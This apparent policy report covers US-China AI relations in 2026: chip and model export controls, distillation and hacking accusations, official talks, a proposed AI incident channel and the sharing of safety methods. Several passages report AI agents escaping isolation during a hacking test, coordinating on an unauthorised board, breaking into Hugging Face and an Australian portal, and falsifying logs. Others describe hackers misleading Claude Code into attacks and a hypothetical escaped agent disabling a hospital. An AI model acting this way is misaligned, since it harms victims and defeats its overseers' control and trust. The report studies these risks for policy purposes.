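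Chinese companies want American chips, and their orders have been low mostly because of their own government. Several Chinese internet companies took about 10,000 H200s each once Beijing let them, and others paid to rent or smuggle better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity" of Chinese orders to China's work on competing chips, Mint reported, but that is only part of the explanation.

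### The rule of November 2026

In November Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for possible chip smuggling. News reports linked her to Chinese intelligence. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about that link, and Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November, but by then the scandal had strengthened those in Washington who wanted tighter chip controls.

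On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that reports monthly.

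"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one of the thresholds for a frontier model in China's draft export rules. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but not the training of a frontier model. It applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

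The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department earlier advised that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and it backed a bill that would have given it authority over such services (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The department now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Anyone in Beijing deciding how far to rely on an American assurance will notice that the department reversed its reading of its own rules and applied the new one retroactively.

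### China's response and its minerals

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But on 24 November Beijing extended the pause on its mineral ban by two months, to 27 January 2027.

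Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the pause lifts only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. Exporters still need ordinary licences and still cannot sell to the American military. The trade truce and a separate pause on rare-earth controls both end on 10 January.

China's share of mineral production gives Beijing considerable power. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in some semiconductors, as well as about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. In 2025, Chinese export controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told Bloomberg that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch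 if Washington's next chip move goes further".

Interrupting rare-earth supplies would have a downside for China, because each interruption gives Americans another reason to build their own mines and refineries. Beijing already seems worried about that. Kok (2026) reports in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* that the ten companies Beijing cut off in June include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Both are central to Washington's plans for a rare-earth supply that doesn't depend on China.

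### Restricting models as well as chips

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how the United States applied export controls directly to AI models in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions on hacking and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

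The order restricted foreigners in general, including allies, not just China. Chinese institutions had already failed to get access to Mythos. They were not part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Dario Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so they have the same flaws to fix. But the analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda.

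### Accusations of copying and spying

OpenAI said in January 2025 it had signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies.

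Most of that evidence is in Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for chip controls. Its figures are specific enough to take seriously, but they don't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. Sixteen million exchanges are probably less than 1 per cent of the text used to train a frontier model, although a model can learn far more per word from a strong model's answers than from ordinary web pages.

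The argument about copying resumed over Kimi K3. Bessent then talked of sanctions, and Beijing alleged double standards. That allegation has some merit, because American developers trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking, but it doesn't establish whether the copying took place.

The spying allegation is more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had deceived the model by presenting the attacks as defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It said a few of the break-ins succeeded, but that Claude sometimes reported passwords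 that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to confirm the attribution. Chinese officials denied involvement and said that China opposes hacking.

China makes accusations too. Xiao writes that China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

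These disputes create practical obstacles to cooperation. To test a foreign model properly, experts have to ask it thousands of questions and record the answers, which is also how a company would copy it. Washington wants to discuss keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, but one of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking allegedly involved the Chinese government. The 2015 pledge on hacking offers limited help because it does not cover ordinary espionage.

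### Do controls buy time for safety?

Frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips, and China can't yet make enough of them. Supporters of controls expect limits on chipmaking machines to prolong that shortage for years. They argue that this keeps Chinese developers behind, so American developers have time to make a dangerous model safe before a rival has an equally capable one. They also argue that Beijing has a reason to offer something in exchange for the chips because it badly wants them.

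There is good evidence for the shortage. If the forecast of rented and smuggled compute was about right, China was going to get nearly 40 per cent of its advanced computing power through routes the United States is now trying to close. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. Even so, the nearly 900,000 American chips his department later approved in six months would have been a very large addition.

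The effect on the models themselves is harder to see because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Chinese developers have stayed six or seven months behind US developers on average since 2023. They have done so with a fraction of the compute, so the controls may have stopped them from catching up. Alternatively, cleverer methods, open publication and copying may matter more than supporters of controls assume.

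How American companies use the lead determines whether it gives them more time for safety. They could spend six months testing a model or building the next one. The September White House accord doesn't require any of them to slow down. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the lead "has to be sustained", a goal with no end point.

Beijing will make concessions in return for relief from the controls only if Washington is willing to ease them, but officials who value the controls for preserving the US lead won't want to trade them away. The truce of late 2025 shows that the two governments can agree to suspend restrictions in exchange for each other's. The United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies, and China suspended its mineral ban and its wider controls on rare earths. But Washington used its concession to get relief from China's retaliation, and neither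 side made any commitment on AI safety.

### Do controls make cooperation harder?

Critics of chip controls expect them to damage cooperation in three ways. First, when Washington holds back Chinese industry in the name of security, Beijing concludes that American talk of AI safety serves the same purpose. Second, Chinese companies that can't rely on American chips invest in domestic ones. Third, as those companies succeed, the two countries depend on each other less, so each has less to lose from a break in relations and less influence over the other.

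Chinese ministries constantly say the first of these, but they would probably say it whether or not they believed it. Still, the American government has made the suspicion easier to hold. Treasury Secretary Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and his department, with the National Security Council, directed the writing of the November rule. Chinese delegates who talk to the Treasury's team are therefore talking to the people who design the restrictions.

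Yet the controls haven't stopped Beijing from talking. Three days after the rule came out, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. This is fairly strong evidence that controls don't make all cooperation impossible, but weaker evidence about deeper cooperation, because the two governments have so far agreed to little that would require either to give up much.

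Huang argues that chip bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local rivals. Amodei disagreed in January 2026, saying that China is determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that sales would only help it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Both men have an interest in the answer, since Huang's Nvidia would profit from the sales and Amodei's Anthropic would face stronger competitors.

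The H200 episode supports Amodei's view of what would happen now. Washington offered chips, and Beijing kept most of them out so that its companies would buy Chinese ones. China had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. But Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 ban never to rely on American supply, and that a licence the next administration could cancel doesn't change that. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022. The controls probably sped up a policy that already existed, and lifting them wouldn't reverse it.

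Nvidia came to depend less on China between 2021 and 2024, even though Chinese customers bought more from it. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) shows China's share of Nvidia's revenue falling from 26 per cent to 13 per cent over that period. Sales to China more than doubled, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew even faster. Chinese purchases may have begun to fall in 2025, when nine months of sales came to $11.3 billion.

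Economic dependence doesn't always lead to peace. China relies on the US for chips, the US relies on China for gallium, and each government has used the other's dependence against it. Both now spend heavily to end that dependence. If they succeed, neither will be able to coerce the other as easily, but they will also have fewer things to trade.

### Should chips be traded for safety commitments?

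The argument for linkage, a deal that exchanges chips for promises about safety, is that China needs a reason to agree to a pause on frontier models, because it is behind and a pause would leave it there. Access to compute is an obvious one. The Iran nuclear deal worked in a similar way, exchanging sanctions relief for limits that inspectors could check. Chips also suit a staged deal, because the seller can stop deliveries if the buyer breaks its promises.

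Whether this would change Beijing's incentives depends on whether Beijing would lose the chips if it broke its promise. In the invented prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual restraint was worth 10 to a government and racing alone was worth 12. Suppose that American compute is worth another 4 to Beijing. If Beijing would lose the compute by breaking its promise, restraint is worth 14 and racing alone is still worth 12, so Beijing no longer gains by racing alone. If it could break the promise and keep the compute, racing alone would be worth 16, and Beijing would gain 2 by doing so, as before.

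Rented computing power would therefore be more useful in bargaining than sold chips, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in a day, while an H200 in Shanghai keeps working for years. The November rule restricts such rentals, though Washington could still grant licences for them as part of a deal.

Linking chip access to a safety deal still has serious drawbacks. More compute would help China build the systems that the deal was meant to restrain. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that older chips would win few concessions, and that it would ask for the newest chips or for chipmaking machines, which Congress is trying to restrict further. A government that expected a reward for adopting safeguards might also put off those it would otherwise have adopted for its own protection.

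Matt Sheehan has a related reason for keeping the subjects apart. He thinks each country should adopt safeguards because it needs them itself. MacCarthy and Schonander build on his idea of parallel action. They want technical experts to exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risk without negotiating terms or taking on obligations. They say Washington shouldn't offer better chips in return for limits on Chinese open models, or use the talks to hold Chinese AI back. They point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which both presidents affirmed a policy each already favoured, after their governments had negotiated when and where to do so.

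Chris McGuire, the former White House official, also separates chip controls from safety talks, though he takes a much harder line on China. He wants tighter controls and the largest possible American lead, and says that neither would rule out cooperation on safety. He also wants the talks to lead to agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think that goal is far too ambitious. An American hawk and an advocate of closer contact can therefore both support talks that leave out chips, while disagreeing about what the talks are for.

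Separation may look less neutral to Beijing, because the United States would keep its restrictions and also get China's help with the risks that worry Washington. That shouldn't matter much for exchanges of testing methods and incident warnings, since China gains from them whatever happens to chips. But McGuire's constraints would mean that China, which is behind, limits its development while the United States tightens its hold on compute, and Beijing would probably want something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander leave room for a separate dialogue on export controls, but the two governments will find it hard to keep the issues apart if they ever negotiate limits on frontier models.

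## Official talks and the channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are far from negotiating limits on frontier models. By early December 2026, their officials had held two exchanges on AI that both governments acknowledge, one in May 2024 and one in September 2026. Their presidents had made one matching statement about how AI may be used, on nuclear weapons, and the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Any other claims about the talks come from only one government.

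| Date | Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | The talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | An AI dialogue would begin | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors (US) |
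| September 2026 | Trade teams, then Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue, another exchange by or in November, and an incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" (US) |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | The presidents discussed AI | Human involvement in major military decisions (US) |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Their foreign ministers set up the dialogue on 26 April 2024, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one.

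MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved to politics and trade. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions. The governments did not hold another AI meeting for more than two years.

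Even so, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it their firmest statement to each other about AI. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still be in control in this sense, even if the warning was wrong. The commitment also gave neither country a way to check what the other's nuclear forces do.

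Trump and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan in October 2025, but talks resumed only after their Beijing summit in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a "protocol" during the summit, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as hackers. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Its spokesman talked about the much broader subject of making AI serve human progress.

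The two governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a useful ambiguity. Such ambiguity is harmless in a slogan but could ruin an incident channel, because both sides need to agree on what counts as an incident.

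*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, before the talks began, some former American officials said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing would not have welcomed this reason for holding them. It is a good way to persuade sceptics in Washington to support talks, but it also comes close to exploiting them.

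### What the governments wrote down in September

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the first session. Instead, the session took place within the trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that the Americans also proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about certain AI incidents that affect national security.

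Holding the AI talks as part of the trade talks is convenient because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng already meet often and have their presidents' attention. But trade officials know more about tariffs than about AI agents, and if the trade talks broke down, the AI talks might stop too.

The presidents signed no formal agreement on AI. Each government published its own list of results, the White House late on 25 September and China a day later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The two lists are very close on AI. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange, which is due "by" November in the American list and "in" November in the Chinese one.

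The White House also said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. China's list uses "AI" throughout, although its foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words. If the American term were taken literally, the channel would not cover incidents involving today's AI systems, because none of them is superintelligent.

Two days later, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had accepted the American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. China had previously favoured broad rules agreed by many countries. The spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. Beijing did accept a narrower format than the one it had promoted, but this is only a small sign of interest because it gave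 up almost nothing by doing so.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China would use their AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that they were setting up a direct channel for warnings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

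The presidents met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

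These versions would have very different effects. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. Those guns would break a rule that covered every military decision, but probably not one about launching major operations. Requiring people to be "involved" is also a weak requirement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people have to make. He also said that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents.

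VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His call covers all AI, but Xinhua doesn't present it as an agreement or mention military decisions. The leaders of China, the United States and Russia also adopted a written declaration in Shenzhen. A Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, says it deals with strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United Nations.

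Trump's description was less specific than Bessent's. The same Romanian report says he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards for AI would be good. When NBC asked what those were, he said they had not gone into definitions.

Bessent probably didn't invent the understanding. It extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, it is compatible with what Xi said, and an American official has little reason to make up a limit on American forces. But he described it while listing the achievements of a trip that had produced few. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, China could use autonomous weapons in a major operation and truthfully say it had never publicly promised not to.

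It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held the round due in November, as no evidence of it has turned up. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one, and neither do Bessent's reported remarks afterwards. Both governments publicised the September exchange within days, so if they stay silent about November, officials most likely postponed the round or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

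There is also no evidence yet that the incident channel works. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not indicate in his speech on 10 November whether it was operating.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The kind of accident the channel is meant for has already happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

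METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to VOA, the agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

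The delay in identifying the attacker would have been a serious problem for an incident channel. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week after the attack ended. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and had obvious reason to suspect an American military operation.

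Hugging Face is American, so this incident stayed within one country, but another crossed a border. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in south-west China. The hospital loses access to its patient records and begins turning ambulances away. To help in a case like this, a channel for AI incidents has to carry a warning from the company to people in China who can act on it.

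The company has to tell its own government first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Both have only some of the rules they would need. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a serious cyber incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The hospital's report would therefore reach Chinese officials quickly. In the United States, California gives large AI developers 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident puts lives in imminent danger, and 15 days for other incidents that its law covers. The federal government has no general equivalent. Chinese officials could easily know about the attack for most of a day before US officials knew whose agent was responsible.

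A different gap would appear if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital. China's reporting rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own systems, and its AI filing rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese company that discovered an agent had escaped from an internal test might therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone.

American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear what would qualify. Triolo suggests one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack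 that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu case meets both tests. If the agent had entered the hospital's booking system and only looked around, the incident would have met only Triolo's.

A low reporting threshold would produce earlier warnings and give the staff practice. It would also produce more warnings, each giving a rival information about which American models misbehave and how. With a high threshold, the staff might first use the line in the middle of an emergency. The governments could combine the two by exchanging regular summaries of minor incidents and immediately reporting any incident that affects hospitals, power grids, banks or armed forces. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes sending warnings about nuclear command systems quickly to both countries' leaders.

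Each country would need someone on duty to send and receive warnings. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI has people who understand the models, but it is not an emergency service. In China, the foreign ministry ran the Geneva talks and the trade team ran the September ones, but neither routinely analyzes computer logs. Chengdu is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so an attack that began there in the afternoon would start in the middle of the night in Washington. The officer on duty would need permission to send a notice without first consulting a cabinet secretary.

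The officer in China also has to know that the message is genuine. AI can imitate a voice on the telephone, and a criminal could use a fake warning to make China disconnect an important network. Journalists have compared the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Despite its name, that line carried text, and its operators tested it every hour. Text is easier to translate accurately than speech, and each side could sign its messages with cryptographic keys exchanged beforehand. Regular test messages would show whether the equipment worked and whether anyone was at the other end.

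The most useful details to share would be when the break-in started, which internet addresses the agent is using, what its task was, which other Chinese systems it has entered, and whether it is still running. China doesn't need the model's weights or details of how the company trained it. Deciding what to share about the software flaw that let the agent in is harder. The hospital has to fix it, but American hospitals may run the same software, and Chinese hackers could use the flaw against them. Washington could first send instructions for blocking the attack, then describe the flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of high tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

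Details also make a warning more believable, which matters because a deliberate attacker could claim an accident too. Suppose a Chinese official puts the chance of an accident at 30 per cent, and Washington simply says it was one. If 90 per cent of innocent governments and 80 per cent of guilty ones would say so, the official's estimate rises only to 33 per cent. Now suppose Washington also lists infected networks that China hasn't found, and correctly announces that the agent will stop at two o'clock. If 80 per cent of innocent governments could do this and only 10 per cent of guilty ones would, the estimate rises from 30 to 77 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a detailed warning is more believable because an attacker would have to give up its attack to send it.

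China then has to answer, though its first reply might only confirm that someone has read the message. In later replies, China would report whether the attack had stopped and send logs that help the company find any copies of the agent. China may hesitate to share logs, because they show what its monitors can see. The two governments could also agree in advance not to retaliate or publicly accuse each other until officials had exchanged a set number of messages. If no reply came within, say, half an hour, the sender would try the embassy and then more senior officials.

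### When calls went unanswered

China and the United States have had crisis lines for decades, but China has sometimes not answered. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans aboard the surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls.

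In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing refused. It later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The two silences probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials seem to have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. An office with standing permission to reply could help with that, but no office can help when Beijing chooses not to talk, as it did in 2023. Chinese strategists have long worried that crisis lines make American forces bolder near China's coast by making risky patrols feel safer. Beijing has also cut contacts to show anger, as when it suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022.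 The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

In 2001 the Americans wanted their crew back, and in 2023 they wanted to explain why they had shot down a Chinese balloon. A warning about an AI agent in a Chengdu hospital would instead give Beijing information it badly needed. There is some precedent for that kind of call getting through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

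The greater danger may be that the responsible government never sends the warning. China's delays over COVID-19 are one reason to expect this, but American companies' lawyers would also advise them to say little until they were sure. Both governments would be tempted to wait in case nobody traced the agent back to them.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, the former White House official who wants tighter chip controls, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The record partly supports this view. The Geneva talks led to nothing for two years, and the Shenzhen meeting added one understanding on AI that only one side has described.

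MacCarthy and Schonander expect the modest technical exchanges they recommend to lead to more. They would leave red lines and limits on releasing models until regular contact had built some trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly urge the two governments to form a habit of talking before they need it. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire also sees some value in talks, which he thinks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

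The two militaries' talks on safety at sea are a useful test of how much regular contact can do. They began under an agreement signed in 1998, three years before the collision near Hainan, but they did not prevent that crisis or get anyone to answer the telephone. Beijing suspended the talks after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed 20 months later, in April 2024. The two sides have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

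Yet the talks have continued through disputes. Officers from both militaries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, days after the new American restrictions on renting chips, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. They reviewed how both forces had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Another group of officers had met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication, and the two militaries plan to write a memorandum on it.

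This record supports a limited case for regular contact. People who meet twice a year learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, even if they don't trust each other. But a serious political dispute can still stop the meetings, and nearly three decades of them have not led to any limit on the forces involved. An AI dialogue could similarly produce a working incident channel without bringing the two countries much closer to restraining frontier models.

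The trade truce ends on 10 January, which will be an early test of the dialogue. If the truce collapses and officials still hold their next AI session, with engineers present, that will be some evidence that McGuire underestimated what the relationship can bear. If Beijing or Washington cancels the session in protest, the AI dialogue will have proved as fragile as the military hotline.

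## Safety knowledge that rivals can share

If American and Chinese engineers attend the next AI session, their governments will have to decide what the engineers may tell each other. Each country would benefit if the other's AI were safer, because accidents can cross borders. But many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, so a country that shares them may strengthen its rival.

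### When a safety method also improves the model

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that would get better ratings. Developers use RLHF to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also helped turn clumsy text generators into products people wanted to use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, points out that developers can use RLHF to instil Communist Party ideology in a model as easily as American values.

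Tests and basic research raise similar problems. A developer can use a test of hacking ability as a target for training a model to hack. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

RAND also worries about safety methods that don't make a model more capable. An army that trusted its AI more might let it handle more weapons, just as better brakes may encourage people to drive faster.

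Sheehan's example of a technique worth giving even to an adversary made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, but a government would need to know more than those two figures. A model could be 25 per cent safer because it insults fewer users, which would do nothing to stop it escaping. The 2 per cent could be an average that includes a large improvement in hacking. The government would also need to know whether the rival would soon discover the technique anyway, because sharing it would then give the rival little advantage. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably find most of what Americans know, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

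The sharing government would also have to predict how its rival would use the technique. Suppose the technique cuts the chance of a serious accident on each task by 25 per cent. If the rival responds by using AI for a third more tasks of the same kind, it can expect about as many accidents as before, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. The rival would also have the more capable models.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

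The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Neither a thief nor an officer acting without orders can use a locked weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that Washington shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

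The United States did not share the locks with China or Pakistan, although RAND thinks circumstances tended to favour doing so. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided in the early 1990s not to help China because officials feared revealing too much about American weapons. American officials had the same worry about Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons. According to RAND, American policymakers also thought Pakistan might keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control of them.

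RAND blames the failures partly on a lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese experts, whereas American and Soviet experts had already been in contact. It therefore wants American experts to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they have nothing sensitive to share. It suggests starting with less technical subjects, such as incident reporting, risk management and how to run an AI safety institute. The United States might also learn from these exchanges, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

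Early contact may have helped, but three examples can't show that it made the difference. Other factors may have mattered too, since the Soviet Union had an arsenal aimed at American cities and the locks were simpler in the 1960s than they later became. The history is better evidence about which technologies are easy to share. A PAL makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful, whereas RLHF also makes a model more capable. Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch suggests that a Chinese developer would be wary of installing American safety software, even if the offer were generous.

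### What the two countries' documents have in common

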